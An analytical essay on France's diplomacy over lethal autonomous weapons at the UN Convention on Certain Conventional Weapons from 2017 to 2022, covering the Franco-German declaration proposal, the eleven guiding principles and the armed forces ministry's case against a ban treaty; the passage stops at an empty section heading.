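# France's position on lethal autonomous weapons at the UN, 2017–2022

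## The Geneva talks and France's place in them in 2017

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, or SALA in French) are weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but still disagree about what the term covers and whether these weapons need their own treaty. France put the subject on the agenda and later publicly rejected fully autonomous weapons, but declined to support negotiations on a ban. Much of the record of that policy dates from June 2017 to May 2022, when Florence Parly was minister for the armed forces, though diplomats outside her ministry did the negotiating.

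### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main text contains only general provisions, and the rules on specific weapons are in separate protocols. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists five, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another, so a ban on LAWS could in principle become Protocol VI. The protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for a preemptive ban, because the parties adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used the weapons in war.

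The obstacle is that CCW parties decide by consensus, a rule that "allows a single country to block a proposal" (Human Rights Watch, *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament*, 2021). The rule applies to small decisions as well as large ones. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted its observers, and the parties met informally instead (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). UN disarmament negotiators have traditionally sought consensus whatever their body's formal voting rules (Prizeman, 2026).

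Whether the consensus rule is a defect depends on what one wants from the CCW. IFSH's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from a Hamburg peace research institute, argues that the rule has repeatedly blocked progress and recommends majority voting. The usual defence is that consensus keeps the big military powers in the talks. Britain said roughly this in October 2017, when it praised the CCW for bringing together states with differing security needs (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 17th meeting*, 2017).

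The history of other weapons offers some support to both sides. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their restrictions on landmines, but most states thought the result too weak for anti-personnel mines and banned those in a separate treaty the following year. States also banned cluster munitions in a separate treaty in 2008. But as Boulanin and Grip pointed out in *Humanitarian arms control*, all the main producers and users of cluster munitions were still outside that treaty in 2014. The choice is roughly between a stronger text without the countries that matter most and a weaker one with them, and much of the argument about French policy concerns that choice.

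### From a French mandate to a formal group

*A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) credits France with starting the multilateral debate in 2013. This slightly overstates France's role, since the UN Human Rights Council had already debated the subject in May of that year, after a report by Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. France brought the debate into the CCW, where it could lead to a weapons treaty.

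Pressure from outside the talks was also growing. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began work in April 2013 and had 45 members in 22 countries by that November. It calls for a preemptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Its coordinator in these years, Mary Wareham, worked for Human Rights Watch, so statements from the two organisations should count as one position.

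Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, chaired the CCW's annual meeting in 2013. On 11 November, he proposed a mandate for a three-day informal meeting on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" (Gandenberger, 2013, *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*). India obtained a phrase tying the talks to the purposes of the convention. Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, also without success. The dispute was presumably about whether the talks would cover weapons already in service. The parties adopted the mandate on 15 November and extended the meeting to four days.

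It was easy to agree to because the chair would write up the discussion "under his own responsibility". According to Arms Control Today's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013), this meant that nobody else had to approve the report. Simon-Michel told the magazine it was too early to say what would come of the process. The campaign, which hoped for a ban, still thanked him by name in *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013).

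Simon-Michel also chaired the meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge* (2014), 87 countries took part and five called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. France was among the larger number that stressed human control over decisions to attack. Its other positions were more guarded, according to Boulanin and Grip. Like the United States, France thought it premature to define LAWS. It wanted the discussion to stay in the CCW and opposed an Austrian proposal for a moratorium on testing and development, arguing that the same technology has civilian uses and a freeze would hamper civilian research. France was therefore already cautious about binding limits three years before Parly took office.

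Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference, held from 12 to 16 December 2016, then created an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the CCW's *Final report* (2017). "Open-ended" means that any party may attend, and according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, so may non-party states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. Despite the group's name, government delegations make the decisions. Unlike the informal meetings, the group had a mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", as quoted in the European Union's *EU Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2017). Agreed recommendations carry more weight than the chair's personal summary that came out of an informal meeting, but any party can block them.

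The group met for only five of the ten days planned for 2017, from 13 to 17 November, under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Davis and Verbruggen explain in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that several states had not paid their dues, and UN financial rules required the money for a meeting in advance. By the time the group met, states had not formally discussed the subject for 18 months.

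Positions at that first session were far apart:

- 22 states favoured a ban.
- The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted a legally binding instrument to regulate LAWS.
- The United States and Russia, with a few others, thought it too early to aim for concrete results at all.
- France and Germany had tabled a joint paper of their own.

The states agreed that the law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons and that a state remains responsible for the weapons it deploys. They also recommended ten more days of talks in 2018.

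### Which weapons count

Participants in the 2017 Geneva talks did not agree on what counted as a lethal autonomous weapon. The definition mattered because it would determine which weapons a ban would cover.

The broadest serious definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines one as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once a person has switched it on. Sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon fires when the reading matches a general "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular target, or the exact time and place of the strike. The definition does not require artificial intelligence.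 It covers mines, rapid-fire systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find something to hit).

Other governments use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) only for machines that operate without human supervision. France took this position in 2014, and under this definition LAWS do not exist yet. Britain went further in the General Assembly debate of October 2017, saying that they "do not and may never exist". There is also disagreement over whether landmines are autonomous. The ICRC considers the landmine a rudimentary autonomous weapon. Jeangène Vilmer, who worked at the French armed forces ministry, classes it as merely automated because it always reacts to the same stimulus in the same way and never learns.

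Davis and Verbruggen report that Gill, in his summary of the 2017 session, attributed the failure to agree to differences over scope. States disagreed about whether to include weapons already in service or defensive systems, and whether to separate full from partial autonomy. Sweden had argued in 2014 that autonomy lies on a continuum, which makes any threshold hard to set. France found the word "lethal" useful for separating human targets from other kinds, but the ICRC objected that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and how vulnerable the victim is.

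The difficulty of defining these weapons is partly real and probably partly tactical. Jeangène Vilmer writes that certain states have used the problem of definition as an excuse to obstruct the debate. Gill responded by steering the first session away from definitions and towards the underlying issues.

### The law a commander has to apply

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A* points out that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no rule written for autonomous weapons. IHL's general rules apply to these weapons as they do to any others, and three of those rules govern nearly every attack.

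Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, or soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the weapon with care, giving a warning where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

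All three call for judgements about particular circumstances, and the ICRC argues that only humans can make them. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements when activating it, before knowing what will trigger a strike or who will be nearby. The ICRC concludes that the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

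This is manageable for some targets. A weapon that reacts to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks carrying soldiers may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. People are even harder to tell apart, since to a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look much like one about to raise it.

The ICRC wants a new treaty, and it concedes that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. On the other side, the Czech Republic argued at the 2014 meeting that machines which outperform humans could reduce casualties and collateral damage. Greater accuracy could have that effect, but it does less to solve the problem of recognizing surrender, which depends on interpreting a situation.

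Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before fielding it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. France has been a party to the protocol since 2001, but the United States has never ratified it. Each state reviews its own weapons, and in 2017 the European Union was still asking for more transparency about how states do this.

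Autonomy makes these reviews harder because a reviewer must be able to predict what the weapon will do in normal use. If its software keeps learning after the review in a way that changes how it selects or engages targets, the ICRC holds that the state must review it again. Most states at the November 2017 session thought these reviews were an excellent tool, but they did not agree that reviews would be enough. States that saw no need for a new treaty had an obvious interest in saying that they would be.

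### Who made French policy

Under the French constitution, the president heads the armed forces and negotiates and ratifies treaties. Emmanuel Macron became president in May 2017, so he had final authority over both weapons and treaties.

The foreign ministry handled the Geneva talks. Jean-Yves Le Drian, its minister from 2017, had been defence minister when France raised LAWS in 2013. Alice Guitton held Simon-Michel's former post as France's permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament. In October 2017 she reminded the General Assembly committee that the CCW had taken up LAWS on a French proposal. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to Parly the following April, with copies to Le Drian, Guitton and Nicolas Roche, the foreign ministry's director for strategic affairs, security and disarmament.

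Parly was minister for the armed forces from June 2017 to May 2022. Her ministry equips and prepares the French forces and includes the procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA). The campaign wrote to her because in March 2018 she had announced a research programme on artificial intelligence for combat aircraft, which the DGA was to carry out with the manufacturers Dassault Aviation and Thales. The ministry's Defence Ethics Committee, which published an opinion on autonomy in weapons in 2021, reported directly to the minister.

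Under the president, Parly had a large say in which autonomous functions France paid to develop and in what the ministry told the public about them. She did not run the delegation in Geneva. The 2013 mandate and 2014 chairmanship came before she took office, and French diplomats produced the proposals France made there from 2017 on.

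## The Franco-German proposal and the guiding principles, 2017–2019

France and Germany put their joint proposal to the GGE's first session in November 2017. It was one of ten working papers in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, with the reference CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, and it offered a middle course between a ban treaty and no action at all. Two members of the French National Assembly, de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), in *Rapport d’information sur les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes*, summarise its proposals:

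- a working definition of LAWS
- a political declaration by the GGE
- measures to improve transparency and trust between states
- possibly a politically binding code of conduct
- a consultative committee of technical experts within the CCW

The declaration was the most important part of the proposal. France and Germany described the commitments it would contain in 2018, in statements collected in *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck, 2018) for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. States would affirm that international law applies in full, that humans are accountable for the design and use of these weapons, and that humans make the ultimate decision to use lethal force. They would also promise "sufficient human control", which meant understanding the weapon, the environment it operates in and how the two interact. Each state would then develop its own practical measures to carry this out.

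The code of conduct would have gone further, with rules for both development and use. But it would have been only "politically binding", so a government that broke the rules would have faced criticism but no legal consequences. For transparency, Germany suggested that states share information about new weapons and give each other access to certain facilities. The committee would only have advised the CCW parties, presumably by keeping them up to date on the technology.

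None of these measures would have created a legal duty to stop researching, building or using any weapon. France and Germany also limited the discussion to fully autonomous weapons, which in their view did not exist yet, so no army would have had to give up weapons it already had.

The first reactions, on 15 November 2017, were mixed. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) reports that Japan called the paper "persuasive and valuable", Italy thought it merited consideration, and Switzerland saw a declaration as a pragmatic and achievable next step. Brazil wanted a treaty but could accept a declaration if it helped states agree on a definition and on the role of IHL. Cuba had concerns about the whole package, and both Cuba and Brazil disliked the idea of an expert committee with limited membership. Algeria would consider voluntary measures only after a binding ban. The United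 States also opposed a declaration, but because it did not want any new instrument at that time.

### The other options in 2018

By August 2018 the GGE was considering four kinds of option, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The report does not link them to countries, but statements recorded by Acheson and by Kayser and Beck show roughly which countries supported which option.

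| Option | What it involved | States |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a treaty | Binding rules to ensure human control, or an outright ban | Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a negotiating mandate; 26 states had called for a ban |
| Political declaration | Non-binding commitments on human control and accountability | France and Germany, with support from Belgium, Bulgaria and Finland |
| Work on existing law | More discussion of how the law applies, and exchange of practice on weapons reviews | Estonia in 2018; Finland, Israel, Sweden, Britain and the United States had favoured national reviews in 2017 |
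| No further measures | Reliance on IHL as it stands | Greece considered the existing legal framework adequate; Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States thought any concrete step premature |

The Austrian, Brazilian and Chilean proposal was the most direct alternative to the Franco-German one. It would have turned the GGE into a negotiating body to draft a treaty "to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of these weapons. Critical functions are selecting and attacking targets. Austria argued that without a clear international rule, each state would interpret for itself what was acceptable. This is a good argument against a political declaration, since "sufficient human control" leaves a lot to interpretation.

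The states calling for a ban agreed less than their number suggests. China joined them in April 2018. De Ganay and Gouttefarde report that it wanted to prohibit the use of LAWS but not the research needed to develop them. They also quote Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer's warning to treat the Chinese position with caution, because China had never ruled out developing and producing autonomous systems.

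Only a few states wanted no concrete step, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among them, and could each block one because decisions required consensus. The United States and Israel stressed possible benefits, such as less collateral damage. Russia said in 2017 that it wanted only "little steps", and it objected to including targeting in a definition, arguing that machines already did some targeting better than people. De Ganay and Gouttefarde describe the Russian approach as obstruction.

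Some states that supported a declaration did not oppose a treaty. Belgium called the Franco-German course the most realistic, but said it did not exclude legal options once the debate had matured. Bulgaria called a declaration an "important interim step". The official report noted a feeling in the group that the options were not necessarily mutually exclusive.

### Why Germany joined France

The German coalition agreement of early 2018 rejected autonomous weapons "devoid of human control" and called for them to be "proscribed around the world". Germany had submitted the joint paper with France a few months earlier and continued to promote it in Geneva, where France called a ban premature.

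*Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations just after the August 2018 session, explains Germany's position as an attempt to please everyone. Many German politicians saw their country as a "civilian power" and disliked military solutions, which made a ban attractive. But the government was also preparing a national strategy for artificial intelligence and may have worried about restricting a technology with civilian and military uses. It also wanted a common position with France, especially after Donald Trump's election, and France would not support a ban.

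The partnership with France seems the more convincing of these reasons for stopping short of a treaty. According to Davis and Verbruggen, the experts on the 2017 technology panel all thought that a ban was unlikely to interfere with peaceful uses of AI. Algeria noted that week that the ban on blinding lasers had not harmed the civilian laser industry. In March 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained that Germany was going along with France's reluctance.

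Germany's statements were also more consistent with its diplomacy than they appeared. In 2018 Germany described the ability to learn and "develop self-awareness" as an indispensable attribute of an autonomous weapon. No army is likely to field a weapon that meets this definition soon, so a state could support a ban on such weapons while giving up very little. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued that the German government should first define "human control" if it wanted to live up to its claim of outlawing LAWS.

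### First step or last step

Frank Sauer, a German expert who attended the talks with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought a political declaration was a good first step. But he told ECFR he worried that some countries would support it "with the aim of making it the last step of the talks". In that case, the GGE would produce a declaration but never reach the ban that the German coalition had promised to seek.

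France argued that only a gradual approach could win everyone's agreement. In December 2018, the deputy Erwan Balanant asked the armed forces ministry, in *Position de la France sur les armes létales autonomes*, whether France supported a total ban. The ministry replied in March 2019 that its "necessarily progressive" approach could establish a consensual, universal and effective framework. It cited the principles agreed in August 2018 as the first results. French diplomats had already said in Geneva that taking the necessary time did not mean a lack of ambition.

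This is a reasonable answer to impatience, but it does not really address Sauer's point. A gradual approach needs a goal, and France and Germany described different ones. Germany said it wanted a worldwide ban. France said in 2018 that a legally binding instrument was neither realistic nor desirable, a stronger claim than that it was too early. France therefore gave treaty supporters some reason to suspect that the declaration was meant to be enough without a treaty.

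The talks went further, though slowly. By September 2025, France and Germany were among 42 states that considered a set of draft rules ready for formal negotiations, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (Moyes, 2025).

### From ten principles to eleven

In August 2018 the GGE affirmed ten "possible guiding principles", "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", but the session produced no political declaration or mandate to negotiate a treaty. The GGE recommended ten days of meetings for 2019. The CCW parties settled on seven, from 25 to 29 March and on 20 and 21 August, plus some informal consultations, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020). De Ganay and Gouttefarde note that Russia tried several times to reduce the time given to LAWS.

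In August 2019 the GGE added an eleventh principle and placed it third, as (c). The CCW parties endorsed the full list that November. In short form, the principles are:

- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS.
- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- (c) Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law.
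- (d) States must ensure accountability for new weapons, including by operating them within a human chain of command and control.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, in accordance with their existing obligations.
- (f) States should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
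- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
- (i) Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate forum, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

None of the guiding principles prohibits a weapon, and many repeat existing law or protect someone's interests. Principle (e) restates the duty to review weapons. Principle (h) fits the case for autonomous weapons that the United States made in a 2018 paper on their humanitarian benefits. Principle (j) addresses concerns about harm to civilian industry, and principle (k) suited France, which wanted to keep the subject in the CCW.

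Principle (c) was the most substantial addition to the ten principles of 2018. Those principles made humans responsible for the use of a weapon but, apart from the reference to a chain of command, did not specify what part people should play in operating it. A commander could in theory be accountable for a weapon while having little influence over it. Principle (c) ties lawful use to human interaction with the weapon, at any stage of its life cycle. How much interaction is needed depends on the operational context and on the characteristics and capabilities of the whole system.

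The idea came from the 2018 discussions, where Gill, the chair, presented a diagram of the points at which humans can influence a weapon: research and development, testing, deployment and training, and use, including the ability to abort. The group later added political direction before development and an assessment after use. Considering all these stages usefully moved the debate beyond whether a person triggers the weapon, and also made it easier to argue that control at an early stage can make up for less control later on. Estonia, for example, held that activities across all the stages must together provide the necessary control, and that the decision to use the weapon was perhaps the most critical point.

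Principle (c) is weakly worded, however. It calls for "interaction" where France and Germany had wanted "sufficient human control", and it sets no minimum. Many delegations thought human control necessary for compliance with IHL, but some had difficulties with the notion, and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". All of them could probably accept "interaction", which can describe both a soldier who approves every strike and one who switches a weapon on and lets it select targets within a set area.

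### The ministers' declaration of September 2019

On 26 September 2019, between the GGE's August session and the November meeting of CCW parties, foreign ministers in New York endorsed the eleven principles through the Alliance for Multilateralism. France and Germany had launched this informal group of governments that year. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, had put LAWS on the agenda. More than 50 foreign ministers attended, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots names Canada, Chile, France, Germany and Mexico among the dozens of countries that endorsed the Alliance's declaration.

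In its short declaration, the Alliance for Multilateralism called on states to help the GGE develop "an effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework" for LAWS. It encouraged them to promote the eleven principles worldwide and to elaborate and expand them. It also wanted the production, use and transfer of future weapons with autonomous functions to be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control". The ministers did not call for a treaty or promise that their own countries would refrain from developing any such weapons.

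In Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Ban Treaty Only Credible Solution* (2019), Mary Wareham welcomed it as "yet another step down the path leading to the inevitable treaty". She said that if the leaders were serious, they should open negotiations on a ban. Human Rights Watch addressed this demand to France and Germany in particular.

Article 36, a British organisation named after the rule on weapons reviews, was less generous. Its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) pointed out that France and Germany had presented the GGE's principles as part of a "political declaration" without changing their content. This allowed the two governments to argue that they had delivered the declaration they had promised. The criticism seems fair. The declaration France and Germany proposed in 2017 would have been adopted by the GGE itself, with the United States and Russia taking part,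 while the one made in New York came only from foreign ministers who were willing to join. The French Foreign Ministry's *Alliance for Multilateralism* presents the "11 Principles" as one of the Alliance's initiatives, although the GGE had already agreed on them in Geneva.

### How much of the 2017 proposal survived

Maas said in November 2019 that the parties had reached "broad international consensus on red lines". His ministry called the principles the first "politically binding" rules on LAWS and said that they contained many of the proposals from a Franco-German draft declaration of 2018. The claim about the proposals is largely right, since the principles cover the application of international law, human accountability, the chain of command and weapons reviews, all of which France and Germany had raised. "Red lines" is an exaggeration, because a state can accept all eleven principles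 and still develop a fully autonomous weapon if it considers the weapon lawful.

The principles omit the most demanding parts of the planned declaration, the commitments to "sufficient human control" and to a human taking the ultimate decision to use lethal force. Principle (b) requires human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, which is less specific.

France and Germany had less success with the rest of their 2017 package. States did not agree on a working definition or produce the code of conduct, and the principles include no measures for sharing information. By the end of 2019, the two countries had obtained part of the declaration's content, in a weaker form, and none of the institutions or follow-up measures. They were still asking for the technical committee in their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), and France again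 suggested creating one in 2024.

French diplomats judged the outcome more favourably. Yann Hwang, who represented France at the disarmament talks in Geneva, told de Ganay and Gouttefarde that the endorsement by consensus was a real success for French diplomacy and that the principles could become the basis of a future international instrument. His view of the consensus was reasonable, since the United States had opposed a declaration in 2017 and Russia had wanted very little, yet both accepted the principles. Doing so required fairly small concessions, because the text mostly confirmed obligations they already recognised.

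Kathleen Lawand, who headed the ICRC's arms unit, told the two deputies that the principles were a good start but did not set norms or identify concrete limits on autonomous weapons. In November 2019 the CCW parties agreed to develop a normative and operational framework by their next review conference, in 2021.

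## Why France refused a ban treaty while rejecting "killer robots"

While French diplomats promoted a non-binding declaration in Geneva, the government in Paris made increasingly firm promises about "killer robots", the campaigners' name for LAWS. Parly's ministry opposed opening negotiations on a treaty to ban them in 2019, but by 2021 she was saying that France would always reject them. The two positions are compatible only if France's promises are read narrowly, and some of the ministry's reasons for opposing a treaty were much better than others.

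### From a condition to a refusal

France's earliest statements on autonomous weapons were fairly negative. In May 2013 it told Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, that it neither had nor planned to acquire robotic weapons able to open fire autonomously. Le Drian, then defence minister, gave a senator the same answer that July. Both statements appear in *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018), a report by the Campagne contre les robots tueurs, the French branch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

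France then weakened its wording. In a paper for the 2016 expert meeting, quoted by de Ganay and Gouttefarde, it said that it would consider developing or using LAWS only if they proved to comply perfectly with international law. According to an April 2018 letter to Parly from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, France said at the GGE's first session in November 2017 that it would not deploy them "unless they can comply with international humanitarian law". The Campaign is a critic, but its account fits the 2016 paper. Under either wording, France could have accepted weapons that complied well enough with the law. Jeangène Vilmer writes that France has publicly renounced fully autonomous weapons since 2013, but its position was less consistent than this suggests.

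Macron dropped the condition in March 2018. When *Wired* asked him whether anyone could ever trust machines to decide to kill without human intervention, he said he was "dead against that", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which quotes the interview. He said a machine could prepare everything and reduce the uncertainties, perhaps to nothing, but "the go or no-go decision should be a human decision" because somebody has to be responsible for it.

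Unlike the 2017 objection, this one would remain even if better sensors and software one day allowed a machine to comply with IHL, because the machine still would not be responsible for a death. However, the commander who sends out the weapon could be responsible instead. Jeangène Vilmer cites the law professor Marco Sassòli, who argued in 2014 that autonomous decision-making does not break the causal chain needed to attribute responsibility. The Campagne contre les robots tueurs thinks this responsibility would only be partial, since nobody can expect a programmer or commander to foresee everything the machine will do once it is active. Macron's argument therefore seems stronger against unpredictable machines than against simple ones with a narrow task.

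### The Saclay speech

Parly (2019) gave the fullest public statement of the policy in *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, a speech to AI researchers at Saclay, near Paris, on 5 April. She described LAWS as weapons that could act without any form of human supervision and could change the limits of their mission or give themselves new ones. She said that no such weapons existed in any theatre of operations, and that France refused to entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. France would not deploy these weapons, she said, because they were contrary to its principles and of no operational interest to a state whose forces respect international law.

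This promise was firmer than the 2017 wording because it no longer depended on how well the machines performed, but it was narrower than what Macron had said a year earlier. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in an area, and nobody approves the individual strikes. The drone would fail Macron's test of a human "go or no-go decision", but it would fall outside Parly's definition of a killer robot as long as it stuck to its mission and someone supervised it.

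Parly set out three principles for military AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of the command. Humans would have to define and approve the rules under which a weapon operates and opens fire, but she did not say that a human must approve every shot.

She also announced two safeguards. Programme directors, military staffs and lawyers would work together to strengthen the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 already required of France. A new ethics committee, with members from inside and outside the ministry, would advise on emerging technologies. Parly inaugurated it the following January (*Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*, 2020). The committee could influence the minister, but in the speech she described it only as an aid to decisions.

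Most of the Saclay speech was about why the French forces needed more AI. Parly promised €100 million a year from 2019 to 2025 for the core technology, and said the real figure was much higher because AI would go into every armament programme. The priorities included intelligence, robotics, cyber operations and "collaborative combat", in which aircraft, tanks, ships and drones share data and act together. When the deputy Kervran raised the subject in the National Assembly that month (*Intelligence artificielle dans les armées*), she answered that it would be irresponsible to let other great powers invest massively and threaten France's operational superiority.

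Parly's later statements mostly repeated her Saclay speech. In December 2019 she published the refusal in English, almost word for word, in Defense News. In May 2021, as Jeangène Vilmer reports, she said that "France says and will always say no to killer robots". "Always" was stronger, but the refusal still applied to fully autonomous machines outside any human control. The more substantial change came from her ministry in 2021, after the ethics committee gave its opinion on autonomy in weapons. According to ActuIA, a French trade publication, the ministry condemned any wish to "develop, use or export" fully autonomous weapons, whereas Parly's speech had only ruled out deploying them.

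Parly's ministry made the case against a ban treaty in a written answer the month before she spoke at Saclay. She said there that an outright ban would not settle the questions AI raises, but she was talking about critical systems in general, with driverless cars as her main example, and she concluded that France should invest in making AI robust and safe.

### The ministry's case against a treaty

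In December 2018 Élisabeth Toutut-Picard, a deputy from Macron's party, put a question to Parly that was close to the campaigners' position. In *Systèmes d'armes létales autonomes* (Toutut-Picard, 2018), she asked whether France would support a preemptive ban, as it had for landmines and cluster munitions, and whether the government planned a national law against autonomous weapons. She also named three French research programmes that were adding autonomy to weapons.

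The ministry replied on 19 March 2019 that opening negotiations immediately would not be the right response. It said that there was no international definition of LAWS, that the technology would not make them possible in the near future, and that the powers able to build them would in all likelihood not ratify a treaty. It did not address the national law or the three programmes.

The missing definition is a poor reason not to negotiate. The Campagne contre les robots tueurs pointed out that states usually settle definitions during negotiations, and that they had also argued over how to define landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons. It added that the political declaration France wanted would need an agreed definition as well. French officials did not seem to think the problem was insurmountable either. David Bertolotti, the foreign ministry's director of strategic affairs, told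 de Ganay and Gouttefarde that when negotiators lack a definition, they usually approach the subject another way. France was doing this by focusing on the interaction between humans and machines.

A more serious concern was that states might agree on a definition France disliked. Emmanuel Bresson, an armaments engineer at the armed forces ministry, told the two deputies that some participants wanted to include automated and remotely operated weapons. A broad reading of "lethal" and "autonomous" could lead to a ban on existing systems that France relied on for part of its defence. This was a good reason to negotiate carefully but a weak reason to stay out of negotiations, particularly since the consensus rule would have let France block any text it could not accept.

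The ministry's technological forecast had a similar weakness. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, French officials had already argued that one "cannot ban something that does not exist". The blinding-laser protocol is a counterexample to that claim. The French campaigners thought a ban would be easier before armies had stocks to destroy, and they considered it immoral to wait for the first victims.

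Whether the forecast was right depends on which weapons it covered. Machines that assign themselves new missions were probably a long way off in 2019, and it's unclear why any army would want one. Weapons that find and attack targets on their own after a person activates them were much closer, so campaigners could be right to worry about these even if the ministry was right about the first kind. By November 2021 GRIP, a Belgian peace research institute, was asking what was known about armed forces' first uses of autonomous weapons (GRIP, 2021).

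### The comparison with mines and cluster munitions

The argument about ratification was the strongest of the three. The ministry asked what a preventive norm would be worth if only the states least likely to build the weapons adopted it. As evidence, De Ganay and Gouttefarde cite the 1997 landmine treaty, which has 164 parties but which the United States, Russia, India and Pakistan have not joined. The cluster munitions treaty has a similar gap. Claire Legras, the armed forces ministry's legal director, added that a ban on states would not bind terrorist groups.

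The Campagne contre les robots tueurs replied that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even in countries that refuse to sign. Its best example is the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, which decided in 2016 to stop making them although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. Investors may also avoid companies that make a banned weapon, and export licences become harder to get. The campaigners credit the landmine treaty with cutting the number of victims by a factor of ten between the 1990s and 2013, but acknowledge that the damage had since increased. A fall that large probably had other causes too, such as the end of some wars, but it suggests that a treaty can work without the biggest military powers.

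It is less clear that the same would happen with autonomous weapons. Many of the countries where mines did the most harm could help solve the problem by joining the treaty. With advanced autonomous weapons, the states that matter most at first are the few with the industry to develop them, and these were the least willing to sign. Campaigners answer that autonomous weapons would spread quickly, because they need no rare materials and are easy to copy once the software exists. If so, commitments from less advanced countries would become more valuable over time. How fast the weapons would spread seems to be one of the main questions in the dispute, but in its answer the ministry mentions proliferation only as a subject of the guiding principles.

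France's record on cluster munitions is awkward for the ministry. When talks on those weapons began, France argued that they were militarily indispensable and that existing law was sufficient, and it did not support the process that led to the treaty. It later reversed its position and signed the treaty in 2008, despite the absence of the major powers. It had destroyed its stocks by 2016, more than two years early.

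One possible reason to treat LAWS differently is their effect on the strategic balance. De Ganay and Gouttefarde report that France thought this effect could be significant, so it would accept limits only if the other military powers, above all the United States, Russia and China, accepted similar ones. Yann Hwang, the French disarmament ambassador, described this reciprocity as the basic logic of arms control.

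Parly had already promised that France would not deploy fully autonomous weapons, whatever other countries did, and had said that they were of no operational interest to a law-abiding army. If that was true, France would have given up very little by accepting a treaty limited to those weapons. The treaty would have legally bound later governments, probably set some limits on development, and included a definition that other states had helped to write. The ministry's resistance makes most sense if it expected a treaty to cover more than the weapons Parly had renounced.

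### The charge of contradiction

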